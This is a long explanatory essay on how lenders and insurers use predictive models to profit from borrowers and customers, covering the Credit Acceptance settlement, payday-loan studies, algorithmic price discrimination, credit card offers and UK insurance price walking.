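Credit Acceptance, one of the largest US finance companies for car buyers with poor credit, has built its business on forecasting *C*. A dealer sells a car on credit and assigns the contract to Credit Acceptance, which pays the dealer a sum up front and then collects from the buyer. According to the company's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*), a statistical model estimates the share of each loan's contractual payments that the company will collect. The model uses the buyer's credit report and application, the structure of the deal and details of the vehicle. The company then sets the up-front payment, aiming to maximise "economic profit", its name for returns above the cost of capital.

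The average contract from 2025 required the buyer to pay $25,423 in principal and interest over five years. Credit Acceptance initially expected to collect 67.0% of this, or about $17,000, and paid the dealer $11,428. The difference of about $5,600 has to cover the company's operating and borrowing costs and, on most loans, a later payment to the dealer. A buyer who paid on time for 27 of the 60 months and then stopped would have repaid the $11,428 even before the company repossessed and sold the car.

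The missing 33% includes cancelled contracts and interest that buyers avoid by paying off loans early, so it is not a default rate. But the figures do show how much non-payment the business can absorb. For loans made in 2022, Credit Acceptance first forecast that it would collect 67.5% of what buyers owed, and has since cut the forecast to 59.3%. It paid dealers 47.4% of the amount owed, so these loans should still bring in more than the company paid for them, though its expenses may use up much of the difference.

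A company can profit from a loan even if it expects to collect less than the principal, because it may have paid the dealer less than that for the contract. Suppose a buyer owes $25,000 over the life of a contract, including $16,000 in principal, and the model predicts that the company will collect 60% of the total. That is $15,000, or $1,000 less than the principal. If the company paid the dealer $11,000, it still expects to gain $4,000 before costs.

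### The case against Credit Acceptance

In January 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, and the New York attorney general sued the company. They alleged deceptive and abusive practices, according to the CFPB's case record, *Credit Acceptance Corporation*, but did not allege that the company treated racial groups differently. Auto Remarketing's *Credit Acceptance responds to suit by CFPB & NY AG* reports their claim that the company could profit even when borrowers defaulted. A supporting brief, described in Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Files Amicus Brief Supporting CFPB Enforcement Action against Credit Acceptance Corporation*, called the loans "designed to fail". The plaintiffs alleged that for 39% of its loans, the company predicted it would not collect the full amount financed.

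In its motion to dismiss the suit, Credit Acceptance (2023) did not dispute what its model forecast. It described the score as an estimate of net collections from all sources, based on past contracts with similar characteristics. But it said that it used the score to decide how much to pay dealers, and that the score affected neither the buyer's terms nor the decision to approve the buyer. It said dealers and buyers negotiated the car's price without the company present. It also said it verified every buyer's income and capped monthly payments at a share of that income.

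Credit Acceptance added that no law required car finance companies, unlike mortgage and credit card lenders, to consider whether a buyer could afford to repay. It also said that without this kind of finance, millions of people with poor credit could not buy the cars they need to get to work. This is a serious argument, because a buyer who eventually loses the car may have earned more in the meantime than the loan cost her, which a forecast of collections does not measure.

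The company also argues in its annual report that sharing collections with dealers aligns the interests of dealers, buyers and the company. Sharing does give dealers a reason to prefer buyers who will pay more. But a payment brings in the same amount whether the buyer can easily afford it or skips the rent to make it, so the arrangement gives neither the dealer nor the company a reason to distinguish the two cases.

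The CFPB withdrew from the case in April 2025, and New York continued without it. A separate group of states had been investigating the company since 2020. On 17 September 2026, the company settled with 40 states, including New York, and Washington, D.C., which also ended the 2023 suit. Claims Journal's *Credit Acceptance Reaches $710M Predatory Auto Lending Settlement With Most States* (2026) reports that the company will forgive $634 million owed by more than 55,000 borrowers, pay $60 million in restitution to others, and pay a $15.5 million penalty. The company denied wrongdoing, and no court decided whether the allegations were true.

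The allegations therefore remain unproven. According to court papers, a mother of two who earned $950 a month got a loan that cost her $260 a month, or 27% of her income. The company allegedly collected $8,400 from her and repossessed the car twice.

The settlement changes what the company can earn from a loan that defaults. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces $694 Million Multistate Settlement With Subprime Auto Lender* (2026), the company must cancel 95% of the debt on certain risky loans that default quickly, and it may not sue those borrowers to collect. Both requirements apply for five years from 2 November 2026. They reduce *C* in the formula for early defaults, so a loan that is likely to default within months becomes a worse investment. The company must also warn buyers before they sign if their loan carries a high risk of default. None of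 these terms depends on comparing protected classes.

### Comparing applicants on either side of a cut-off

Profit forecasts don't show whether a loan leaves borrowers worse off than they would have been without it. Default rates don't either, because people who take out payday loans are often in financial trouble already. If a third of them default on some other debt within a year, many might have done so without the payday loan.

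Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt (2018) avoided this problem in *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*. Their data covered 99% of the payday loans approved in the UK over two years, matched to borrowers' credit files. According to ISER's *How do payday loans affect consumer finances?*, which describes an earlier presentation of the work, the data also included declined applications for comparison.

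The method, called regression discontinuity, relies on lenders giving every applicant a credit score and usually rejecting those below a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 500. Someone who scores 501 is very similar to someone who scores 499, but is far more likely to get the loan. If their finances later diverge, the loan is the most plausible cause.

An analyst first plots a later outcome, such as default on other debts, against the score. She fits one line to applicants below the cut-off of 500 and another to those above it, and measures the jump between the lines at the cut-off. If 30% of applicants just below the cut-off later default on another debt, compared with 33% of those just above, the jump is 3 percentage points.

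This understates the effect of a loan, since some rejected applicants borrow from another payday lender and some approved applicants change their minds. Suppose 20% of those just below the cut-off get a payday loan from somewhere, compared with 70% of those just above. Crossing the cut-off then raises the chance of getting a loan by only 50 points. The analyst divides one jump by the other:

$$\text{effect of a loan} = \frac{\text{jump in the outcome at the cut-off}}{\text{jump in the chance of getting a loan at the cut-off}} = \frac{0.03}{0.50} = 0.06$$

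In this invented example, a payday loan raises the chance of default by 6 percentage points among people who get one only because they scored above the cut-off of 500. The result is credible if nothing else changes abruptly at that score and applicants cannot manipulate their scores to land just above it. The second condition is more plausible because applicants rarely know a lender's cut-off.

Gathergood and colleagues found that payday loans briefly eased borrowers' shortage of cash and led them to take on more credit. Over the following months, the loans caused persistent increases in defaults and pushed borrowers over their overdraft limits. The loans would have looked helpful if outcomes had been measured only in the first few weeks.

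The estimates apply only to people near the cut-off, so borrowers with much higher scores may have done better. The study doesn't measure how much lenders earned from the people they harmed. Evidence from the United States also points to harm. Melzer, in *The Real Costs of Credit Access*, used geographic differences in how easily low-income households could reach a payday lender. He found no sign that access eased hardship, and households with access had more difficulty paying their mortgage, rent and utility bills, as Carol did.

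### From the cut-off to a price cap

The cut-off method was especially useful to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), where Guttman-Kenney and Hunt then worked. Parliament had ordered the FCA to cap the cost of payday loans by January 2015. A cap reduces what a lender can collect from each borrower, so some customers who were only just profitable become unprofitable, and lenders raise their cut-offs. The people who lose access are therefore mostly those who scored just above the old cut-off, and the method measures outcomes for these people.

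In its final rules, published in November 2014, the FCA estimated that its price cap would leave about 70,000 people, or 7% of payday borrowers, unable to get a loan. Its analysis found that the loans tended to leave these borrowers worse off, so it argued that the cap would protect them. On that view, the fall in approvals was a benefit of the policy. If the loans had helped these borrowers, the FCA would have had to weigh their loss against the savings for everyone who could still borrow.

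The cap limits daily interest and fees to 0.8% of the sum borrowed, default charges to £15, and the total cost to 100% of the sum borrowed. Someone who borrows £300 therefore never pays more than £300 on top of the principal.

This makes Ben's loan unprofitable. At 0.8% a day he would owe at most £72 in fees for a 30-day month, or £288 over four months. If he then defaulted on the principal, the lender would lose £12 before costs instead of gaining £100. Because total cost is also limited, the lender could at best break even on a borrower who never repaid any principal, however long they paid fees.

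The cap protects Carol less well. She could still pay £288 in fees and then repay the £300 by falling behind on her rent, which would leave the lender £288 ahead. The cap saves her £112, but a lender can still profit from a loan that she can repay only by going without something else.

The number of payday loan problems reported to the charity Citizens Advice halved within three months of the new regulations, according to the University of Nottingham, where Gathergood works. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than the cut-off study, because the FCA had tightened other rules on payday lenders in 2014, and because complaints would also fall if lenders made fewer loans, even if the people they turned away were no better off.

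### When marginal borrowers gain

A field experiment in South Africa led to the opposite conclusion about expensive loans. For *Expanding Credit Access* (2007), Karlan and Zinman worked with a lender that charged an APR of 200%. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, describes the sample as 787 applicants whom the lender had rejected under its normal criteria. A loan officer had then reviewed each application again and judged the applicant not "egregiously uncreditworthy". The lender reconsidered a randomly chosen group of these applicants for a loan, so they and the remaining applicants should have been alike in other respects.

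The published version, *Expanding Credit Access* (2010), reports significant net benefits for borrowers across a wide range of outcomes. For example, they were more likely to have kept a job and less likely to have gone hungry. J-PAL, a research centre that also specialises in randomised trials, reports that borrowers felt more stressed, but that men had fewer symptoms of depression. The lender profited from the loans, but much less than from its loans to more creditworthy customers.

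The two studies are easier to reconcile given how lenders set their approval cut-offs. A lender that maximises profit approves people until the next borrower would cost more than she brings in, but borrowers need not start to lose from loans at the same point. In South Africa, the lender rejected people who would have gained from a loan and would also have been profitable, so its cut-off was too strict for both sides. In the UK, loans hurt borrowers just above the cut-off.

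The loans and borrowers differed too. The South African loan officers screened out the riskiest applicants by hand, and a loan that pays for transport to work may be worth a great deal to someone who would otherwise lose the job. The studies also used different measures. Credit files record missed payments but not whether borrowers ate enough or kept their jobs, so a borrower could do worse in the UK data while doing better by some of the South African measures. The South African result does not refute the British one, but it does show that a high interest rate alone is not proof of exploitation.

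### Do borrowers see repeat borrowing coming?

Most of Ben's losses come from rolling the loan over. If he expected to repay in a month, he misunderstood the deal, because he thought borrowing £300 would cost him £100. If he knew from the start that he would probably pay for four months, he may still have borrowed out of desperation or a lack of willpower, but not because he misunderstood the deal.

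Allcott, Kim, Taubinsky and colleagues (2022), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, asked customers of a US payday lender how likely they were to take another payday loan within eight weeks, then checked how many did. On average, borrowers put the chance at about 70%, and about 74% borrowed again. Experienced borrowers were right on average, but inexperienced borrowers underestimated the chance by around 20 percentage points.

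The team also offered some borrowers a reward for staying out of payday debt and measured how much they valued the offer. Many valued it more than the money alone would explain, which suggests that they wanted help to stop borrowing, even though they could predict their own behaviour fairly well.

These results weaken the claim that payday lenders profit mainly from customers who don't realise they will borrow again. Lenders may still be exploiting borrowers' need, and a smaller group of new customers may still misjudge the cost. In an economic model based on the researchers' estimates, banning payday loans made borrowers worse off, while limiting repeat borrowing could make them somewhat better off. This supports milder regulation than the British evidence might suggest, partly because the model gives considerable weight to borrowers' own choices.

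### What approval rates would show

In the Credit Acceptance case, a comparison of approval rates might show almost no disparity. The company says its programmes let dealers sell cars to people regardless of credit history. If it accepts nearly everyone whose contract meets its conditions, the adverse impact ratio will be close to 1 whatever happens to the buyers afterwards. A comparison of interest rates could also miss part of the cost, because a dealer can make up for a low payment from the finance company by charging more for the car. The settlement requires the company to prevent dealers from raising prices because of a buyer's creditworthiness, and caps the price for certain buyers at 109% of the car's retail book value.

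Closing a gap in approval rates can add to harm, as in the mortgage scenario, depending on who the new borrowers are. Most of them probably gain if they resemble the rejected applicants in South Africa, but the extra loans do harm on average if they resemble the people near British lenders' cut-offs. The ratio of approval rates would look just as good if the lender had found the new borrowers by aiming expensive loans at minority neighbourhoods.

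Wider access to credit understandably counts as success. Lenders have a long history of refusing credit to minority applicants who could have repaid it, and refusing someone a fair loan harms them. The statute that created the CFPB makes access to financial markets one of the agency's purposes, as Credit Acceptance pointed out in its defence. The company's annual report presents its loans as a way for people to own a car and improve their credit scores, which may well be true for buyers who keep the car and repay on time.

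The same measure can also count against a lender that becomes more careful. Suppose a lender approves 800 of 1,000 applicants in each group, then stops making loans that borrowers could repay only by missing rent or other bills. If the protected class has lower incomes, more of its members will be turned down. If the lender now rejects another 200 of them and another 100 people from the comparison group, approvals fall to 600 and 700. The ratio of approval rates drops from 1 to about 0.86, below the 0.90 cut-off that the Upstart monitor used, and the lender has to explain a disparity that arose because it stopped making unaffordable loans.

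## How does an algorithm profit from people's mistakes?

The American payday borrowers were nearly right, on average, about how often they would borrow again. But customers in other markets often misjudge what they are buying, and a firm can profit from their mistakes.

Suppose Erin believes a product is worth £100 to her, when it is really worth £60. A firm predicts what she is willing to pay and charges her £95. She expects to gain £5 but loses £35. Farid pays the same price, but the product really is worth £100 to him, so he gains £5. If the product costs £40 to supply, the firm makes £55 from each of them.

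Demand-based pricing can take away most of Farid's gain, but it can't leave him worse off than if he had bought nothing, because he would refuse to pay more than £100. Erin has the same limit, but hers is £40 too high. The law professor Oren Bar-Gill told Harvard Magazine that the harm is "significantly larger" when people pay more because of a greater cognitive bias than when they do so because they are richer or like the product more.

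Several kinds of mistake can put a customer in Erin's position. A borrower with present bias, who gives too much weight to the present, plans to clear her credit card next month, then puts it off when next month comes. A lender can attract her with a low introductory rate and profit from the delay. Inattentive customers keep paying for things they have stopped using. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (Balzer and Young, 2026) cites recent research by Einav, Klopack and Mahoney in which consumers systematically failed to cancel subscriptions they no longer valued. Over-optimistic people buy gym memberships because they expect to go more often than they do. And someone who can't follow the wording of an insurance policy may assume that it covers everything, which lets the insurer add costs she won't discover until she claims.

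### What sales records leave out

Outside an invented example, it is hard to say what a product is really worth to someone. The firm doesn't need to know. Suppose it offers Erin and Farid's product at £55 to some customers and £95 to others, chosen at random, and records who buys:

| Customers | Buyers per 100 at £55 | Profit at £55 | Buyers per 100 at £95 | Profit at £95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who shop late at night | 50 | £750 | 40 | £2,200 |
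| Everyone else | 50 | £750 | 10 | £550 |

A model trained on these records would charge late-night shoppers £95 and everyone else £55. If the 40 late-night buyers are all like Farid, they gain £200 between them, and if they are all like Erin, they lose £1,400. The records and the firm's profit would be the same in both cases. The model uses time of day, which is associated with paying more, and has no variable for bias.

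Online platforms can have this problem even if they want to serve their users well. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) points out that they optimise what they show people using clicks and viewing time, and have little or no data on how much users benefit.

A firm may still learn about its customers' mistakes if those mistakes later cost it money through refunds or lost business. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a model of a platform that offers products to a user who slowly learns how good they are. Some products are "glossy", meaning they look better than they are. The platform can predict which products will look glossy to a user because it has seen how similar users reacted (*A model of behavioral manipulation*). If the gloss wears off quickly, AI benefits users. If it lasts, the platform can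 profit by showing them glossy products of low quality, and it can do this more as the number of products grows. Insurance seems closer to the second case, since many policyholders never make a claim and so never find out what their policy covers.

Such targeting can arise without anyone designing it, as an example from advertising shows. In November 2025, Horwitz and Tham of Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. According to the documents, people who click on scam adverts are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system tries to match adverts to users' interests. Meta charges suspected scammers higher rates to discourage them, and a spokesman said the documents gave a selective view. But a system that treats a click as a sign of interest will tend to send more scams to the people most likely to fall for them.

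Similarly, a measure of customer value based on spending cannot distinguish a gambling addict from a rich person who enjoys betting. In a British case, a recovering addict sued Sky Betting and Gaming, alleging that its profiling and personalised marketing had fuelled his addiction, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's case summary (2026). The company denied wrongdoing. The Christian Institute says in *Gambling giant unlawfully bombarded suicidal gambler with ads* that the company selected him for marketing as a "high-value" customer while he was heavily in debt. The High Court ruled for him in January 2025, but the Court of Appeal found that the judge had taken the wrong legal approach to consent, and the case will return to the High Court, according to SBC News' *Sky Betting and Gaming data consent case to return to High Court* (2026).

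### When personalisation helps and when it harms

In *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen (2023) explain when this kind of prediction hurts customers. They consider sellers who use algorithms to charge people different prices or steer them towards different products. They compare what changes when a seller stops treating everyone alike in markets where consumers are well informed and rational with what changes in markets where consumers lack information or have behavioural biases.

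Bar-Gill and colleagues conclude that personalisation generally benefits informed, rational consumers. Lower personalised prices can let people buy products they would otherwise go without, and better targeting can help someone with diabetes find a suitable health product. The same techniques often harm consumers who are poorly informed or biased, because the seller can identify the mistakes that raise each person's demand. Bar-Gill and colleagues accept that real markets contain both kinds of consumer and that sellers exploited mistakes long before machine learning, but they argue that algorithms make the problem considerably worse.

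Bar-Gill and colleagues also argue that algorithms will often reduce discrimination by race and sex in consumer markets. One plausible reason is that a seller with detailed data about a customer has less need to use her race or sex to guess what she will pay. Talia Gillis, a legal scholar who also works on exploitation, disagrees when it comes to credit. Bar-Gill and colleagues concede that the exploitation of mistakes can fall disproportionately on women and people of color.

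If they are right about the general trend, disparities could fall while exploitation rises. Suppose 1,000 people in the protected class and 1,000 in the comparison group buy a product worth £60 to each of them. At first, sales staff set the prices, charging the protected class £55 and the comparison group £45. A disparity test would easily detect this 22% gap, but nobody pays more than the product is worth to them.

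The firm then lets an algorithm set the prices. In each group, 30% of customers wrongly believe the product is worth £100. The algorithm charges these people £95 and everyone else £55, so the average price is £67 in both groups and the gap disappears. The 600 mistaken customers lose £35 each, or £21,000 in total. The firm no longer discriminates by race or sex, but a disparity test would not detect that it now exploits customers' mistakes.

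Bar-Gill and colleagues want regulators to look for discrimination based on what customers know and how well they reason. One of their proposals is to write limits into a firm's algorithm on how differently it treats sophisticated and unsophisticated customers. This also compares groups, but someone would first have to identify which customers belong to each group.

Bar-Gill and Sunstein extended the argument in a 2025 book, *Algorithmic Harm*, which emphasises that unrealistic optimism and a focus on the short term can expose people to serious harm. In a 2026 reply to the book's critics, they discuss the costs of forbidding personalisation and accept that their preferred remedies face feasibility problems.

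### Why it matters why customers overdraw

Charging customers different prices can increase total welfare even when some pay more, but *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) shows that this often fails when the firm sorts customers by how likely they are to make mistakes. In the paper, naive customers are those who don't foresee charges they will end up paying, and sophisticated customers are those who do.

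Their simplest example is a bank with no competitors and no costs. It charges a maintenance fee for an account and an overdraft fee of *a* dollars for each dollar overdrawn. Light users overdraw 2 − *a* dollars, and heavy users overdraw 4 − *a*. If 40% of customers are heavy users and the bank has to offer everyone the same account, the most profitable overdraft fee is $0.80 per dollar. This fee is inefficient because it discourages overdrafts that customers would value and that cost the bank nothing.

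Now suppose the bank learns which customers overdraw often. If they do so because they value the convenience, they will pay a lot for an account with free overdrafts, so the bank drops their overdraft fee to zero and charges them a high maintenance fee instead. These customers are worse off, but the inefficiency disappears.

Customers who overdraw by mistake, perhaps because they mistime their bills, won't pay extra for free overdrafts that they don't expect to use. The bank can profit from the mistake only through the overdraft fee, so it raises the fee to $2. A naive customer pays $3 for an account she values at $3, expecting never to overdraw, and then pays $4 in overdraft fees.

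| Why heavy users overdraw | Can the bank identify them? | Overdraft fee per dollar | Heavy user's gain | Total welfare per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They value it | No | $0.80 | $4.40 | $7.08 |
| They value it | Yes | $0 for everyone | $0 | $7.40 |
| By mistake | No | $0.80 | −$1.60 | $4.68 |
| By mistake | Yes | $2 for heavy users, $0 for others | −$4.00 | $4.20 |

Total welfare here is the bank's profit plus its customers' gains and losses. Better information raises total welfare when heavy users know what they want and lowers it when they are making a mistake. In both cases, the bank sees a group of customers who overdraw $2 more than the rest.

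Competition doesn't solve the problem, because customers don't shop around for the best price on something they don't expect to buy. With perfect competition and a single account for everyone, banks use the overdraft fees from naive customers to make the account cheaper, which also benefits sophisticated customers. Once banks can tell the two groups apart, this subsidy ends. In the example, sophisticated customers' gain falls from $5.32 to $5.00 and naive customers' gain falls from $3.72 to $3.00, while the banks make no profit either way.

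In a credit market, lenders can exploit present bias by lending too much. Heidhues and Kőszegi find that they keep increasing the loan until

$$u'(b) = 1 - \alpha\,\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}$$

where *b* is the size of the loan, *u′*(*b*) is what the last pound of it is worth to the borrower, α is the share of naive borrowers, and β is the weight a naive borrower puts on future payments when the time comes to repay. Lending is efficient when the last pound is worth exactly £1. If β is 0.8, a naive borrower will put off repaying even at 25% interest, though she expected to pay on time. With 40% naive borrowers, lenders stop when the last pound is worth only 90p. If they know that a borrower is naive, they continue until it is worth 75p, because they expect to collect 25p of interest that she didn't plan to pay.

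Lenders who can identify naive borrowers therefore lend them even more, and lend sophisticated borrowers less. The harm from lending more to naive borrowers outweighs the benefit of lending less to sophisticated ones if borrowers tend to save more when their future is uncertain, as studies find most people do.

Sorting customers by naivety doesn't lower total welfare in every market. Some phone contracts charge heavily for extra minutes, and sophisticated customers give up useful calls to avoid the charge. If the phone company could identify these customers perfectly, it would drop the charge for them, and total welfare would be as high as possible. When car dealers sell worthless extras such as rust-proofing to naive buyers, knowing who is naive doesn't change total welfare, because the dealers would offer the extras anyway. But moving money from a customer to a firm doesn't change total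 welfare either, so neither result shows that naive customers are safe. In the models that Heidhues and Kőszegi studied, whenever sorting customers by naivety makes someone better off, it makes someone else worse off.

### What card issuers put in the post

When Heidhues and Kőszegi wrote their paper, there was little direct evidence that firms sort customers in this way. *Do credit card companies screen for behavioural biases?* (Ru and Schoar, 2020) provides some of the best. It uses data on more than 1.3 million credit card offers sent by post to US households between 1999 and 2016. The research company Mintel pays a panel of more than 4,000 households to pass on their card offers, and records each household's income, education and other characteristics. The main analysis uses about 850,000 offers from before 2008, three-quarters of which have complete scans.

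Ru and Schoar called a charge back-loaded if the customer pays it only after using the card, such as a fee for paying late, a fee for exceeding the credit limit, or a higher interest rate after missed payments. They combined the main terms of each offer into a score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best captures how the offers differ. The score rises with late fees, over-limit fees and low introductory rates, and falls with annual fees and regular interest rates.

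To measure how well a charge was hidden, they used software to read the scans and record the page and type size of each term. They also applied several formulas for how hard a text is to read, including the Gunning Fog index:

$$\text{Fog} = 0.4\left(\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 100\,\frac{\text{complex words}}{\text{words}}\right)$$

A page that averages 20 words a sentence, with 15% complex words, scores 14, which is about the average for these offers.

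Only 6% of offers mentioned the late fee on the envelope or first page, and those fees tended to be lower than those that appeared only further back. Every offer with cash back or air miles mentioned the reward there. A customer who is short of cash might sensibly choose a card with low initial costs and higher charges later. If issuers were designing cards for such people, they would have reason to display those terms clearly, so it matters that they hide the fees.

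Less-educated consumers received more back-loaded offers. Compared with people who had not finished high school, people with graduate degrees received offers with late fees about 2% lower, over-limit fees about 4% lower, and higher annual fees, which are easy to see in advance. They were also 11% less likely to get a low introductory rate. Offers to less-educated people were more likely to leave the late fee off the first page, and their back pages, which carried most of the detailed terms, were harder to read.

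These comparisons control for income, age, household composition, state and card issuer. Differences in creditworthiness don't seem to explain the results, which held when Ru and Schoar added credit scores in a separate check. Income had the opposite effect from education, with richer people receiving offers with higher late fees than poorer people with the same education. The least-educated group also received more offers that were worse than another available offer on all 14 terms measured. An issuer gains little from sending such an offer to someone who will compare it with the better one.

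Education is not a protected class in US credit law, so a lender that compared its offers only by race and sex could miss this pattern.

### What happened when borrowers became safer

Lenders that target people who misjudge the cost of borrowing risk not being repaid, because those people may be unable to pay. Ru and Schoar used increases in state unemployment benefits to test whether card issuers took this risk into account. Higher benefits make people who lose their jobs more likely to keep up their card payments, so lending to them becomes safer, but their education and ability to understand a card offer stay the same.

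Between 1999 and 2007, some states raised their maximum benefits by 10% or more within a year. Ru and Schoar compared changes in offers in those states with changes elsewhere over the same period. After an increase, late fees rose by about 91 cents, or 2.7%, and the share of offers with low introductory rates rose by about 12 percentage points. Issuers also became less likely to mention late fees and penalty interest rates on the first page. Regular interest rates and annual fees barely changed overall. The shift towards back-loaded terms was larger for less-educated households, and the back pages of the letters they received became harder to read.

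Competition for safer borrowers could explain the low introductory rates, but it doesn't easily explain why issuers moved the fees out of sight. The pattern makes more sense if issuers saw that lower expected defaults let them exploit mistakes more aggressively. A model that predicted the profit from each mailing could produce the same result automatically, since lower expected defaults would raise the predicted profit on cards with these terms.

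The study has important limits. Its main data are nearly two decades old, and a 2009 federal law has since restricted several of the fees, although Ru and Schoar say that including offers up to 2016 gives very similar results. The data show which offers people received, but not who accepted them or what they paid. A 2% increase in a late fee adds less than a dollar, so the data don't show large losses for anyone. Agarwal and colleagues, whom Ru and Schoar cite, found earlier that cardholders paid about $14 a month in fees on average, and that these payments fell by about 75% over four years as people learned to avoid them. Education is only a rough guide to who will make a mistake. The study doesn't show how issuers chose whom to target, so it can't show that a trained model found the pattern by itself.

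### Can customers learn to protect themselves?

If cardholders learn from their fees, exploitation may limit itself. Balzer and Young study a firm whose customers can become sophisticated, but only by spending time and effort. A customer does this if the loss she would avoid outweighs the time and effort. The firm therefore has to choose between taking a lot from a few naive customers and taking less from many.

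For example, suppose that the cost of becoming sophisticated is spread evenly between £0 and £100 across customers. If the firm takes *d* pounds from each naive customer, a share *d*/100 of its customers will learn to avoid the charge. Its profit from exploitation, per customer, is

$$d\left(1-\frac{d}{100}\right)$$

which is highest at £50. Half of the customers remain naive, and the firm makes £25 per customer. If nobody could learn, it would take much more from each of them. The possibility of learning therefore protects even the people who never learn.

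This protection can make well-meant policies backfire. If a financial education campaign mostly reaches people who would have learned easily without it, the customers who remain naive are the least likely to react to a higher charge, so the firm may raise it. Balzer and Young show that customers can end up worse off overall.

AI assistants that shop on a customer's behalf might reduce the effort required. Bar-Gill and colleagues expect them to reduce the harm but not remove it, because sellers have structural advantages. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) finds that an assistant can reveal how much its user is willing to pay by acting faithfully on the user's behalf, even if the seller has no browsing history. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a market with four biases that a platform and its sellers can exploit. Position bias, the tendency to favour options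 in prominent positions, accounted for 79% of the harm when it was the only bias at work. Without position bias, manipulation by sellers left consumers better off, because the sellers' efforts then worked against the platform.

Learning also protects customers less when each charge is small. Balzer and Young cite the subscription research to show that people don't find it worth checking for forgotten subscriptions that cost little each month. In their model, the firm cannot observe how much effort a particular customer would need to learn to avoid the charge. An algorithm that could predict this from her past behaviour would let the firm charge each customer just less than the amount that would make her check. In the example above, nobody would then learn to avoid the charge, and the firm's profit per customer would nearly double, from £25 to just under £50.

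## What happens when prices depend on how likely a customer is to leave?

Home and car insurers have come close to charging each customer the most she will pay without comparing prices. Every year, insurers send customers a renewal price, and many customers pay it without checking what other insurers charge. An insurer that can predict which customers will do this can charge them more than others who pose the same risk.

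### From a renewal forecast to a price

The insurer needs two forecasts for each customer: the expected cost of her claims, and the chance that she will renew at each possible price. To estimate the second, it has to see how people react to different prices. Suppose it takes 2,000 similar customers and quotes half of them £10 more than the cost of covering them, and the other half £20 more. If 900 of the first half renew and 800 of the second, the insurer loses 1% of these customers for each extra pound it charges. If it runs the same test on another type of customer, and 975 and 950 renew, it loses only 0.25% for each extra pound.

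Call the amount above cost *m*, and suppose that the chance of renewal is 1 − *bm*, where *b* measures how sensitive the customer is to price. The insurer's expected profit from her is

$$m(1 - bm)$$

A higher *m* brings in more if she stays but makes her more likely to leave. The two effects balance when 1 − 2*bm* = 0, so the most profitable margin is

$$m^* = \frac{1}{2b}$$

For the first type of customer, *b* is 0.01 and the best margin is £50. For the second, *b* is 0.0025 and the best margin is £200. If both cost £300 to cover, the first pays £350 and the second pays £500. The cost of cover does not appear in the formula for *m*\*, so none of the £150 difference reflects risk.

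The simplified straight line implies that half of all customers leave at the most profitable price, however sensitive they are, but real insurers keep many more than that. One reason insurers charge less is that when a customer leaves, they also lose the profit they would have made from her later. If the insurer expects to make *F* pounds from her in later years, it maximises (*m* + *F*)(1 − *bm*), and the best margin falls to 1/(2*b*) − *F*/2. With *b* at 0.01 and *F* at £40, the insurer charges £30 above cost instead of £50, and the chance of renewal rises from 50% to 70%.

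Most of the UK insurers that the FCA studied priced in roughly this way, and only one applied the same margin to all its business. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices Interim Report* (2019) describes "retention models", which predict how a price change will affect renewals, and continual tests of small price changes to keep the predictions up to date. Firms' pricing models used between about 50 and 400 facts about each customer. These included some that plausibly affect risk, such as whether a home has a smoke detector, but also where the customer shopped, which web browser she used and what time of day she bought the policy.

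Insurers cannot directly observe whether a customer knows she is getting a poor deal, so they look for signs. The FCA's *General Insurance Pricing Practices Market Study Final Report Annex 3* (2020) gives the example of someone whose mortgage lender refers her for a buildings insurance quote. She may be less sensitive to price, and less likely to shop around at renewal, than someone who comes from a price comparison website. Firms may also spread a price rise over several years if they think a sharp increase would prompt people to look elsewhere, which helps explain why price walking is gradual.

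### Six million high prices

For its study, the FCA collected records from 24 insurers and intermediaries covering 2014 to 2018. The records described about 6 million home and motor policies, many of them over several years. To compare customers with different risks, it calculated a customer margin for each policy:

$$\text{customer margin} = \frac{\text{premium} - \text{expected claims cost}}{\text{premium}}$$

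If the premium is £100 and the insurer expects to pay £76 in claims, the customer margin is 24%, which was about the average for motor insurance. The average for home insurance was 38%.

The measure uses the insurer's expected claims, so a burglary doesn't lower a customer's margin. The FCA's *General Insurance Pricing Practices Market Study Interim Report Annex 1* (2019) explains that the measure leaves out costs such as marketing and distribution, as well as separately priced add-ons and the interest on monthly instalments, so it is not a profit margin. It also depends on how each firm forecasts claims.

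The FCA called a margin high if the premium was at least 50% above the market average for the customer's risk. In the motor example, that means a premium of at least £150 and a customer margin of at least 49%. In 2018, 8% of motor customers paid high margins, as did 20% of customers with combined buildings and contents insurance and 37% of those who insured only their contents.

The FCA estimated that 6 million policyholders across both markets paid high prices that year, and that they would have saved £1.2 billion, or about £200 each, if they had paid the average for their risk. The £1.2 billion shows how widely prices varied, but it doesn't measure how much customers as a whole overpaid. Some of the 6 million had received discounts in earlier years, and insurers that lost the £1.2 billion would probably have tried to recover some of it from other customers.

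Margins rose with tenure, the number of years a customer had stayed with the same insurer. After controlling for other characteristics, such as age, the FCA found that customers of more than ten years had margins 32 percentage points higher than new customers in home insurance, and 25 points higher in motor insurance. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices Final Report* (2020) gives average prices for a typical risk:

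| Policy | New customer | Customer of more than five years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | £285 | £370 | 30% |
| Buildings | £130 | £238 | 83% |
| Buildings and contents | £165 | £287 | 74% |
| Contents | £56 | £138 | 146% |

This pattern could have arisen without price walking if low-margin customers were more likely to leave. To check, the FCA followed customers who had joined in 2014. Margins on those who stayed rose over the next four years, and the FCA found no strong evidence that those who left had been paying less.

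However, among customers paying high prices, about a quarter of those with home insurance and nearly half of those with motor insurance had been with their insurer for less than four years. A regulator that compared only new and long-standing customers would miss many of the people who paid the most relative to their risk.

### Who paid more?

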